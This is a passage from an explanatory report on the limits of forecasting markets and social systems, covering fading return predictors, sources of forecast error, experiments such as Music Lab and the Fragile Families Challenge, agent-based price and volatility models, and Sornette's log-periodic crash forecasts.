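Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to investing across borders protect the patterns abroad. Evidence from large companies, whose shares are usually the easiest to trade, gives some support for this. For predictors that had been similarly profitable in both places, returns among large companies fell by about 80% in the United States and by 25% to 38% in major foreign markets, so part of the gap remained even for these shares. The comparison does not measure the barriers directly, but it suggests that publicity has a large effect only where enough investors can act on it cheaply.

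In the United States, little profit is left in trading on published predictors. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 of these predictors and excluded the smallest companies, which most large funds can't trade in useful amounts. The table gives the median monthly return before trading costs.

| Period | All companies | Smallest companies excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
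| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Luck could explain most of the differences between predictors in the bottom right-hand cell, because their returns varied only slightly more than they would by chance if none of them worked. The best predictor earned 0.66% a month, but Chen and Welch's adjustment for luck reduced this to 0.06%. Trading costs would reduce returns further. Chen and Welch cite research in which such portfolios replace about 40% of their holdings each month, at a cost of roughly 0.2%, nearly three times the median return before costs.

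## How much uncertainty would a correct model leave?

A modeller who had measured every feedback loop in a market correctly and knew exactly how traders respond to prices would still get some forecasts wrong, for the same reason that nobody can reliably forecast the roll of a fair die. Watching more rolls can correct a mistaken belief that the die favours sixes, but once someone knows the die is fair, more rolls won't improve their guesses, which will still be wrong about five times in six.

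Statisticians call the error that more knowledge could remove epistemic, and the error that would remain aleatoric, after the Latin word for dice. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use a closely related split:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among cases that look identical in the forecaster's data. Learning error comes from forecasting something other than the average outcome for those cases. Suppose half of a group of identical-looking companies will grow by 2% next year and half by 6%. The best single forecast is 4%, which is off by 2 points every time and has a squared error of 4. A forecast of 5% is off by 3 points for half the companies and by 1 point for the rest, so its average squared error is 5. A better algorithm could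 remove the extra 1, which is learning error, but not the irreducible 4.

More information could remove the 4, though. If the faster-growing companies are the ones that have just won a large contract, a forecaster who knows about the contracts makes no errors. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that "irreducible" means little unless researchers specify what information the forecaster had. In their view, we can't tell how much of today's error is aleatoric because we don't know what data will become available.

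### When small errors grow

Forecasts can fail even if nothing happens by chance. For example, a rule might double a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drop any whole number before the decimal point. Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.2 again. A forecaster who measured the starting value as 0.201 would be off by 0.002 after one step, 0.004 after two and 0.128 after seven.

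If the error has to stay below 0.1, these forecasts are useful for six steps. With a measurement a thousand times more precise, 0.200001, they are useful for 16. In general,

useful periods ≈ log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten doubling times. If errors in a market doubled every trading day, that would be two trading weeks. If they doubled every quarter, it would be two and a half years.

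*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines the predictable time horizon as the time over which forecasts stay accurate enough. In its example, farmers need weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time. If forecasts meet that standard only up to ten days ahead, spending heavily on monthly forecasts would not help them.

Mathematicians call systems with this kind of error growth chaotic, and some of Brock and Hommes's simulated markets are chaotic. To forecast a real market that worked this way, a modeller would need precise starting figures for the share of traders using each rule, which nobody records. Chaos limits forecasts of frequencies less than forecasts of exact values. From nearly any starting value, the doubling rule produces numbers that fall in each tenth of the range about a tenth of the time, so a forecaster who has lost track of the exact value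 can still predict how often it will exceed 0.9.

### An urn with two balls

Chance events early in a process can also have lasting effects, which researchers call path dependence. A Pólya urn, for example, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next ball has a two-thirds chance of being red.

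The probability of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, and so is the probability of drawing blue twice. That leaves 1/3 for one of each. Likewise, after 100 draws, the number of reds is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at the start it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Even a forecaster who knows the rule perfectly can then do no better than predict 50%, with a typical error of 29 percentage points.

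After 100 draws, the forecaster can make a much better prediction. Suppose 70 of them were red, so the urn holds 71 red balls out of 102. The long-run share of red is 95% likely to be between about 60% and 78%.

Many studies of social systems score forecasts with R²:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecasts / mean squared error of always forecasting the average)

An R² of 0 means that the forecasts are no better than always guessing the average, and an R² of 1 means that they are perfect. For the urn, the best possible R² after n draws is n/(n + 2).

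| Draws seen | Best possible R² | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 4 |

The same process can therefore be unpredictable or highly predictable, depending on when the forecast is made. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, warn against confusing the two cases. A film's opening-weekend earnings are a good guide to its total earnings, but a studio deciding which film to make doesn't have that information yet.

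Wu (2026), in *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow*, found a similar improvement in forecasting how strongly the sharing in a chain of social media posts would run in one direction, using about 58,000 chains. With less than 30% of a chain visible, between 51% and 72% of forecasts were within 20% of the final value. That share rose to more than 80% with 50% to 60% of the chain visible. However, someone watching a live chain can't tell when half of it has appeared, because they don't know how large it will become.

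### Few crises and changing rules

The urn's rule never changes, and anyone can start again with two balls. Financial crises provide much less evidence. Suppose a country has had four banking crises in 100 years. The best estimate of the annual probability is 4%, but the record is consistent with anything from about 1% to 10%. Another century with four more crises would only narrow the range to about 2% to 8%. More data could remove this uncertainty in principle, but they arrive too slowly. Some researchers argue that the largest crashes are unusually predictable because they arise differently from ordinary falls, but there are even fewer of these crashes on which to test the claim.

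The rules may also change before anyone has learned them. Suppose a trading strategy earns an average of 0.5% a month, with a standard deviation of 4%. The average would take 256 months, or more than 21 years, to reach twice its standard error. By then, other investors may have found the strategy and removed the profit. Using only the last five years of data would leave a standard error about as large as the return itself. Yan and Rahal's division of error assumes that the relationship between the data and the outcome stays the same, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

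### Eight histories of the same songs

Researchers would ideally measure how much an outcome depends on chance by rerunning history from the same starting point. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports two experiments that did this on a small scale. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

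In each experiment, the website randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups. The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, or "worlds", also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs, no downloads and similar participants, so any differences between them came from chance and from people's reactions to one another.

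*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that participants in the first experiment, which showed the songs in a random order, had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song. In the second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity, the chance was almost 50%.

Success was more unequal when people could see others' choices. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song gets every download, ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the first experiment's eight worlds and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second's. The independent group's coefficient was lower in both experiments.

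Success was also harder to predict. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. Two groups of people will differ somewhat by chance even without social influence, so the researchers estimated that difference by repeatedly splitting the independent group in half. The differences between worlds were significantly larger. They were also about 50% larger in the second experiment than in the first, although this increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

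Quality still affected a song's success. Songs that were popular in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and unpopular ones rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. A song's average rank across the eight worlds was also similar in the two experiments, with a correlation of 0.93. A forecaster could therefore have predicted a song's average success fairly well, but not its success in a particular world.

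A third experiment recruited 2,930 generally older and more international participants. Seeing others' choices again made success more unequal and less predictable, but success seemed less unpredictable than in the second experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because participants listened to about twice as many songs, so good ones were less likely to go unnoticed. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a related experiment that reversed the popularity figures shown to its 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last for the market as a whole.

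Salganik and colleagues concluded that social influence inherently limits prediction, however much skill or information a forecaster has. Their experiment supports this for forecasters who know about the songs and participants' tastes in general. A forecaster who also knew which people would arrive in each world, and in what order, might have done better.

### Predicting retweets

Martin and colleagues looked for a limit to prediction in a system with far more data. They tried to predict how many times other users would retweet a Twitter post containing a link. Their data covered 852 million posts by about 51 million users in February 2015. They fitted their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

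A post's content had almost no predictive value, with an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as follower count, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the user's earlier posts raised it to 0.42. For the 183 million posts with complete information, the best result was 0.48, compared with about 0.34 in an earlier study. The user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the information combined.

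They then simulated retweeting on an artificial network of 7 million users, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge. A post's quality was the average number of further users to whom each user passed it on, which corresponds to the branching ratio for price moves. They ran 8 billion simulations, including 1,000 for each combination of user and quality. These repeated runs started from identical conditions, so any differences between them were due to chance.

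When all posts had the same quality, chosen to match the average number of retweets on Twitter, the highest possible R² was 0.93. When quality varied by 15% around an average of 0.2, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew the quality of every post. Martin and colleagues think the limit fell because some posts then had higher quality, and retweet counts for these posts vary more by chance.

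Errors in the forecaster's estimate of quality lowered R² further. With quality fixed at 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error rose from 20% to 30%.

Martin and colleagues concluded that realistic limits are probably close to the 0.48 they achieved. The simulations show that chance can impose such a limit, but its level depends heavily on how much quality varies, which nobody has measured on Twitter. They also took the success of a single variable as a sign that much of the remaining error is random, but the other variables may have been the wrong ones. For example, a post may spread because a celebrity happens to be online when it appears, which none of their variables recorded.

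### Thousands of facts about a family

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether many researchers working on the same data could predict life outcomes where one team might fail (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The 160 teams used data on 4,242 US families with a child born around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables for each family, covering the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent or other main carer had lost a job. They could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

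The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.19 means the typical error was only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child. The organisers compared the entries with a simple regression that used four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning, were only slightly better than the regression, and many others were worse.

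The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that the choice of method was not the main problem. But because all the teams had the same data, the errors could have come from either chance or missing information. The sociologist Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

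To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. He was attending an online school and had spent that term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother eventually moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. The researchers also found important facts that a survey could have recorded, but they didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

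Yan and Rahal are more optimistic. They cite newer studies that used administrative records or essays written by children and achieved higher accuracy. These studies show why a low score on one dataset is not a permanent limit, but they covered other populations and outcomes, so we can't tell from them how far the Fragile Families scores could rise.

### What a failed forecast can't show

Forecasters can fail to predict something that a correct model would predict exactly. Many computer random-number generators, for example, apply a fixed formula to a starting number, called a seed. Someone who knows the formula and the seed can predict every number, but a forecaster who sees only the output may fail every time. If many forecasters fail, they may all be missing the same information.

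Stronger evidence of an intrinsic limit comes from knowing the rule, as with the urn, or from repeated runs under the same conditions, as in Music Lab. Economists have neither for real markets, because they don't know all the rules and can't rerun 2008 with the same banks to see how often Lehman fails. A failed market forecast shows that a particular method didn't work with particular data. Repeated failures by varied methods make a limit more plausible, but they can't show where it is.

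### From songs to shares

Traders can see one another's choices through prices and trading volumes, much as Music Lab participants could see downloads. *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (Colbaugh and Glass, 2009) groups bubbles and crashes with fads and political revolutions, where people become more likely to do something when they see others doing it. The laboratory asset markets described earlier support the comparison, because groups facing the same price rule produced very different price patterns. But those participants only submitted forecasts, so nobody could make money by trading against the group.

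Real traders can profit from wrong prices through arbitrage, which in its broad sense means buying assets that are too cheap and selling ones that are too expensive. Nobody in the Music Lab experiment could profit by betting against an overrated song. Suppose that an asset will certainly pay 100 next year, interest is zero, and early enthusiasm has pushed its price to 120. Traders can borrow the asset, sell it for 120, and settle the loan for 100 next year, keeping 20. Their selling pushes the price towards 100, whatever the early buyers did. Arbitrage can therefore make prices less path-dependent than song downloads. It works less well for ordinary shares, which have no fixed final payment. An overpriced share may double before it falls, and traders who bet against it may run out of money first.

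Arbitrage also makes it harder to profit from whatever remains predictable. If investors could trade a claim on the urn's long-run share of red, its price would already include the best forecast, as the wheat contract's price did. After 100 draws, investors could forecast the share quite accurately but couldn't expect to profit from the forecast. Early popularity could remain a useful predictor in Music Lab and on Twitter because neither had a traded price that included the forecast.

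The R² limits from these studies therefore don't carry over to market returns. Lux's best result for the German stock market corresponds to an R² of about 0.03, and that could have been luck. Yet if returns follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a model with a genuine R² of 0.02 would predict their direction correctly about 54.5% of the time. Over many trades, that could be very profitable if trading costs were low.

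## Do agent-based models forecast prices and volatility better than simple methods?

Agent-based models have to beat simple benchmarks that have already defeated many other methods.

### Benchmarks that are hard to beat

In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested models that explain exchange rates using economic conditions such as interest rates and the money supply. These models had a higher out-of-sample RMSE than a random walk, as Gusella and Ricchiuti recount in *A State-Space Approach for Time-Series Prediction of an Heterogeneous Agent Model* (2022), even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of the economic variables, which a real forecaster would not have known. In 2019, Yin-Wong Cheung and three co-authors tested a wider set of models and again found that none consistently beat the random walk on squared error, though some were better at predicting direction.

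Forecasters of the whole share market often try to predict the equity premium, the return on shares minus the return on a safe investment. The usual benchmark is the average past premium, the equivalent of a random walk with drift. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, retested 17 older predictors and 29 newer ones on data through 2021. More than a third of the newer ones no longer worked even on the data used to fit them. Half of the rest did poorly out of sample, so at most about ten of the newer ones passed both tests.

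The M6 competition tested forecasters in real time on 50 large US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). It ran for twelve four-week rounds, starting in March 2022. For each asset, teams gave the probability that its return would rank in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. The benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth, which requires no information. Teams could use any data they liked, but no more than about 23% of them beat this benchmark.

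Teams also chose investments, and the best forecasters did not tend to be the best investors. Some of the investment rankings may reflect tactics. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) uses a simplified model of the competition to show that a team can greatly improve its chance of a top rank by adjusting its bets to its current standing. For example, a team that is behind can give itself a chance to overtake its rivals by betting differently from them, even if its forecasts are no better.

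The result can also depend on the years chosen. Makridakis and colleagues show that Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, far outperformed the S&P 500 from 1965 to 2022, but the two performed about equally after 2002.

### A trader model that halves the error

Delli Gatti, Gusella and Ricchiuti (2024), in *Endogenous vs Exogenous Instability*, report a much better result for an agent-based approach. They turned a model of fundamentalists and trend followers into statistical equations and fitted these to monthly values of the S&P 500. In one version, the shares of the two groups are fixed, and

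p(t) = F(t) + k[p(t−1) − p(t−2)]

Here p is the logarithm of the price, F is the logarithm of fundamental value, and k is again the trend followers' share times their reaction strength. The researchers estimated fundamental value from dividends. For example, if companies will pay dividends of 40 and the average dividend yield is 2%, fundamental value is 2,000. They estimated that trend followers make up 31% of the market and that k is 0.54, so price swings die out.

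In the other version, the market switches between periods when fundamentalists dominate and periods when trend followers do. If fundamentalists dominate this month, there is a 94% chance that they will next month too, compared with 92% for trend followers. This version forecasts the change in price instead of its level.

Delli Gatti and colleagues fitted the fixed-share and switching versions of the model to 325 months of data and forecast each of the next twelve months. They then moved the data forward by one month and repeated the process until they had 24 forecasts for each horizon. The fixed-share model's RMSE was 4.19 times that of a random walk at one month and 1.56 times at twelve. The switching model's RMSE was 1.28 times that of the random walk at one month, which was not a statistically significant difference, 0.73 times at two months and 0.48 times at twelve.

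Month-end values of the S&P 500 show roughly how large these errors were. The table gives the typical error of a random walk without drift over the same months, along with the estimated errors of the two trader models, which are the random walk's error multiplied by the published ratios.

| Months ahead | Random walk | Fixed-share model | Switching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 15% | 4.7% |
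| 6 | 7.2% | 14% | 4.3% |
| 12 | 11.4% | 18% | 5.4% |

The fixed-share model does badly at one month because its forecast starts from the dividend-based value, which can be far from the market price, while the random walk starts from the latest price. At longer horizons, the ratio of the model's error to the random walk's falls, but only because the random walk's error triples. The model's own error doesn't fall. Delli Gatti and colleagues nevertheless interpret the falling ratio as a sign that prices converge to equilibrium in the long run.

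The switching model's errors are harder to explain because they barely grow with the horizon. Errors in forecasting a share index normally do grow, since more news arrives in twelve months than in one. Trend following can't be the reason, because the estimate of k in this version is only 0.04, so a 5% rise in prices one month adds just 0.2% to the next month's forecast.

### Was the comparison fair?

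The switching model's advantage could be partly explained by a lack of drift in the random walk it was compared with. The S&P 500 rose by about 44% from the end of 2016 to the end of 2019, and a random walk without drift would have forecast no rise. Delli Gatti and colleagues don't say whether their random walk included drift. Adding the index's average growth since 1990, about 7% a year, would have reduced the random walk's twelve-month error from 11.4% to about 7.4%. The ratio of those two errors is 0.65, so this change alone would have produced much of the reported improvement.

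If their random walk included a drift, the switching model's result is even stranger, because its twelve-month error would be about 3.5% (7.4% × 0.48), smaller than its one-month error.

The test may have used information from after the forecast date. The fixed-share model needs the fundamental value for the month it is forecasting, and Delli Gatti and colleagues don't explain how they obtained future dividends. For the switching model, they say they used a formula for forecasting one month ahead. If they gave this formula the actual prices up to the month before each target, their "twelve-month" forecasts were really one-month forecasts, which would explain why the errors hardly grow. Their description doesn't make clear whether they did this, but rerunning their code could show it.

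Even without these problems, the evidence would be thin. The 24 twelve-month forecasts overlap and together cover only 35 months, less than three years. The Diebold-Mariano statistic at that horizon is 3.3, but the formula Delli Gatti and colleagues give shows no adjustment for overlap. If the forecasts contain only about as much information as three separate ones, the statistic falls to about 1.2. When they repeated the exercise with horizons of up to 24 months, the switching model's ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.00 at one month and fell to 0.33 at twelve months. They ended the data in 2019 to avoid the effects of COVID-19, so the test leaves out the crash of early 2020.

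### Forecasting tomorrow's price

In *A calibration procedure for analyzing stock price dynamics in an Agent-based framework*, Recchioni, Tedeschi and Gallegati (2014) tested Brock and Hommes's model over much shorter periods. They fitted it to 200 days of data for each of four share indices, forecast the next two days, and repeated this daily from December 2011 to February 2012. Their more accurate version started each forecast from the latest actual price. Its average error when forecasting the S&P 500 one day ahead was 0.25%, compared with 0.63% for a random walk, and it predicted the direction correctly on 79% of days.

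If the model was equally good at predicting large and small moves, an investor trading on its forecasts would have gained about 0.37% a day before costs, enough to multiply their money by about 2.5 over a year. The model's advantage over the random walk mostly disappeared in forecasts two days ahead, where its average error for the S&P 500 was 0.78%, against 0.82% for the random walk. For the European and Chinese indices, the model did worse than the random walk at that horizon.

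The fitted parameters make the one-day results hard to believe. The model forecasts that tomorrow's deviation from fundamental value will be roughly today's deviation multiplied by the trend followers' share of traders and by their reaction strength. For Japan's Nikkei 225 index, about half the traders followed the trend and their reaction strength was 1.92. The forecast deviation is therefore 0.96 times today's, so the forecast price is almost the same as today's price. A random walk also forecasts today's price, so the two methods should have had nearly the same error. Yet Recchioni and colleagues report errors of 0.42% for the model and 0.73% for the random walk.

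One possible reason is that their formula for the random walk adds random noise to today's price, which a proper random-walk forecast doesn't do. If the noise were as large as a typical daily price change, it would raise the average error by about 41%. Removing it would lower the random walk's error to about 0.52%, still well above 0.42%.

The model may also have used a price it was supposed to predict. Recchioni and colleagues describe fitting the model on data up to day 200 and forecasting day 201, but their instructions use observed prices up to day 201. This may just be a numbering mistake, but if it isn't, their one-day results are not real forecasts.

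### Better over longer horizons?

Some tests on exchange rates look more promising. Gusella and Ricchiuti describe a study in which Eelke de Jong and colleagues modelled seven exchange rates from 1979 to 1998. A model whose traders switched between strategies beat both a random walk and a version in which the share of traders using each strategy was fixed, and it did better at longer horizons. The rates came from the European Monetary System, whose members had agreed to keep their currencies within set bands. Traders therefore had a reason to expect these rates to return to their official levels, which they don't have for most currencies.

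Sebastiano Manzan and Frank Westerhoff found a similar pattern for major currencies against the dollar from 1974 to 1998, with no predictability in the short term but some in the long term. Ron Jongen and colleagues also beat a random walk, using a model based on surveys of exchange-rate forecasts. In their test, letting traders switch strategies made no difference to accuracy.

There is good reason to expect trader models to do better over long horizons. If prices take years to return to fundamental value, that movement would hardly affect next month's price but could greatly affect the price in five years. This is hard to test, because even 25 years of data contain only five separate five-year periods.

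Researchers have also tested trader models of the share market, but not always against a simple benchmark. Carl Chiarella and colleagues found that one trader model forecast US share prices better than another. This is little evidence that either is useful, since both could be worse than a random walk. Gusella and Ricchiuti also compared two trader models, one in which fundamental value followed a random walk and one in which it came from dividends. The dividend version's RMSE was 5% higher at one month and 36% lower at 24 months. These figures compare it with the other trader model, not with the random-walk benchmark.

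### Working backwards from prices

In 2013, Jan Wiesinger, Didier Sornette and Jeffrey Satinover tried to infer traders' behaviour from prices. Using minority games and similar models, they had a computer search for simulated traders whose combined behaviour matched past market data. They then used those traders to predict whether the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index, would rise or fall.

This method can easily fit the past too closely. Suppose each rule depends on whether the market rose or fell on each of the last three days. Each rule must then specify whether to buy or sell after each of eight possible patterns, so twenty players with two rules each involve 320 choices between buying and selling. A year of trading has only about 250 daily rises and falls. Many different sets of players could match that year well but produce different forecasts for the next day.

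A model that usually predicts the right direction may still lose money. Suppose the price moves by an average of 1% a day and each day's trading costs 0.1%. A model that is right 55% of the time gains 1% on 55 days out of 100 and loses 1% on the other 45, for an average gain of 0.1% a day, which only covers the costs.

A model's accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how many other models were tried. If someone tests 20 useless models on 250 days of data, the best will be right on about 56% of days on average, by luck. Neither Delli Gatti and colleagues nor Recchioni and colleagues say how many other models they tried, and neither group deducts trading costs.

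### Forecasting volatility

Agent-based models have a better record with volatility, although their main rival is also strong. Lux and Morales-Arias (2010), in *Relative Forecasting Performance of Volatility Models*, note that researchers have generally found GARCH difficult to beat over short horizons. The most common version, GARCH(1,1), forecasts the variance of returns, which is the square of volatility:

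tomorrow's variance = c + a × (today's return)² + b × (today's forecast variance)

Suppose the model's three parameters are a = 0.08, b = 0.90 and c = 0.02, and volatility is normally 1% a day. After a 4% move on an otherwise normal day, the forecast variance for tomorrow is 0.02 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.90 × 1, or 2.2. The forecast volatility is the square root of this, about 1.5%. For the 20th trading day after tomorrow, the forecast volatility is about 1.3%.

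Barde (2016), in *Direct comparison of agent-based models of herding in financial markets*, compared three herding models with ARCH-type models, the family of statistical models that includes GARCH. He used daily returns from 24 share indices and exchange rates, and scored each model on how well its predicted range of returns for each day matched the actual return. Franke and Westerhoff's model did best of the three herding models, but he generally could not distinguish its performance from that of an ARCH-type model. It needed more parameters to perform this well, seven that Franke and Westerhoff had fitted and three that they had fixed in advance.

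Barde's comparison measures how well the models fit the data, not how well they forecast new data.

In *Bringing an elementary agent-based model to the data*, Ghonghadze and Lux (2016) fitted a simple herding model to long records of share indices, exchange rates and the gold price, then used it to forecast volatility. Overall, its forecasts were about as accurate as those of GARCH(1,1), and they often contained useful information that the GARCH forecasts lacked.

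The similarity is not surprising, because both models forecast volatility in much the same way. The herding model was used to compute the best linear forecast, which for volatility is typically a weighted sum of past squared returns, not to predict what each trader would do. The weights depend on how slowly volatility fades in the fitted model. A GARCH(1,1) forecast is also a weighted sum of past squared returns, plus a constant. In the example above, its weights are 0.08 for today, 0.072 for yesterday, about 0.065 for the day before, and so on. The herding model can improve on this if it gives a better estimate of how long turbulence lasts.

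A model that is no more accurate than GARCH can still be useful when combined with it. If two forecasts have the same typical error and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the typical error by about 5%, because the errors sometimes cancel. If the correlation were 1, averaging would not help.

Statistical models can also supply this extra information. Lux and Morales-Arias tested four of them on artificial data, where they knew which model had generated each series. One was the Markov-switching multifractal model, which multiplies together several components of volatility, some of which change often and others rarely. It gave the best forecasts apart from the model that had generated the data. Combining forecasts from different models was also more accurate than using a single model that had not generated the data. Lux and Morales-Arias cite studies in which models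 that allow volatility to fade more slowly forecast better than GARCH over long horizons. A herding model that adds information to GARCH(1,1) might therefore add little to a forecast that already combines several statistical models.

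## Can complex-systems methods warn of a crash?

A GARCH model's volatility forecast rises sharply after a day of large price swings, too late for anyone who wanted to sell beforehand. Some physicists and economists have looked for earlier signs in the shape of a price rise, how quickly markets recover from small shocks, and the pattern of loans between banks.

### The case for predictable crashes

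Didier Sornette, who co-wrote one of the studies of self-triggering price moves described earlier, has argued for decades that crashes may be easier to predict than ordinary days. In *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, Sornette (2008) points out that a system's broad behavior can be predictable even when its details are not. His example is rule 110, a simple computer-generated pattern of cells. In general, the only way to find out exactly what it will do is to run it. But when Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and tracked only the blocks, a simpler, more predictable rule described them.

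Sornette also argues that crashes have special causes. He thinks they come from amplifying mechanisms, such as herding, that build up beforehand and leave traces. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he calls such events "dragon-kings". If a crash were just a small fall that happened not to stop, nothing would distinguish it at the start. A review, *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), lists runs of losses in financial markets among the places where researchers have found dragon-kings. It adds that the evidence is inconclusive in several cases, because dragon-kings are rare and hard to tell from unusually large ordinary events.

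Simulated markets give some support to the idea that complex-systems methods can warn of a crash. In minority games and similar models, traders' rules sometimes all point the same way whatever happens next, which makes the market's next moves briefly predictable. Sornette reports that these "pockets of predictability" are surprisingly common, including in real price data.

Still, a crash can have a special cause without any early warning. The bank run Merton described was nothing like an ordinary day's withdrawals, but it began with a rumour.

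### A curve with an end date

Sornette's best-known method is the log-periodic power law, or LPPL. It describes a bubble as

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos[ω ln(t_c − t) + φ]

where p(t) is the price at time t. The formula has seven parameters:

- t_c is the critical date, when the bubble is most likely to end.
- A is the logarithm of the price at that date.
- B, which is negative in a rising bubble, sets how strongly the price climbs towards A.
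- m, usually between 0.1 and 0.9, sets how sharply growth accelerates. If it were 1, growth would be steady.
- C sets the size of the oscillations around the rising curve.
- ω sets how quickly the oscillations speed up.
- φ shifts them earlier or later.

Suppose that the price at the critical date is 200, B is −0.2, m is 0.5, time is in months, and there are no oscillations. The price is then about 90 at sixteen months before the critical date, 110 at nine months, 134 at four months and 164 at one month. Successive rises of 22% take seven, five, three and one months. With oscillations added and ω at about 9, the intervals between peaks halve each time, so the peaks might fall 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before the critical date.

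Growth like this can't continue, so the formula has an end date. But *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) explains that the theory links the acceleration to a rising risk of a crash, not to a fixed date. The bubble may burst before the end date or level off.

Researchers estimate t_c by fitting the curve to past prices. Sornette's group repeats the fit for many start and end dates, discards fits with implausible parameters, and, for those that remain, refits the curve to artificial series with similar errors. The middle 60% of the resulting estimates of t_c form one forecast window, and the middle 90% form a wider one.

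In *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit (1999) reviewed eight crashes from 1929 to 1998. Every major crash they knew of in the previous two decades that had followed a long bubble had shown the pattern. Their claim is about missed crashes and doesn't address how often the pattern appears without a crash following.

### Forecasts sealed in advance

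In November 2009, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues began a stronger test, described in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), by registering forecasts before the outcomes were known. They kept each forecast secret for about six months but immediately published its digital fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the file that would no longer match if the file were changed. They also promised to reveal every forecast, including the failures.

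| Asset | 60% window for the end | What happened | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 Oct – 29 Nov 2009 | Growth stopped, and an 11% fall came about two weeks after the wider window closed | Success |
| European corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 – 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had already slowed, and the largest later fall was 0.7% | Ended before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 – 25 Feb 2010 | 13% fall | Success |
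| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 – 16 Mar 2010 | 12% fall, then a rebound | Partial success |

The researchers counted a change from fast growth to a plateau as the end of a bubble. If they had required a fall of at least 10% starting inside the window, gold and cotton would have been the hits and Brazil a miss. They admitted that they had not precisely defined success beforehand. Cotton had also fallen by similar amounts during the previous year, so a window of two and a half months might have caught such a fall by luck.

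In May 2010, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues registered four more forecast windows in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010). The window for the Nasdaq Composite ran from 5 July to 12 August. The index had already peaked on 23 April, and by early July it had fallen 17% and was about to recover.

The largest set came in November 2010, when Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky gave windows for 25 assets in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010). They later scored their own timing, using a method they called "somewhat subjective". They rated 15 forecasts good, five neutral and three bad, while two have no score. The top score went to the forecast for the FTSE 100, a British share index, whose 60% window ran from 27 November to 26 December. The index rose by almost 7% in December before levelling off.

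Most of the 25 forecasts also concerned a single episode, so they were not separate tests. At least 20 of the assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data. In 21 cases the wider window had opened before that day.

With the first four forecasts included, 17 of 29 succeeded by the researchers' own count. Nobody can count the crashes they missed, because they scanned thousands of price series each week and named only those with the strongest signals. The researchers set out to show that their forecasts were better than chance, but this requires a comparison group. For each forecast, they could have picked another asset that had risen as fast, then checked how often these assets stumbled in the same windows.

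### Why the date is hard to estimate

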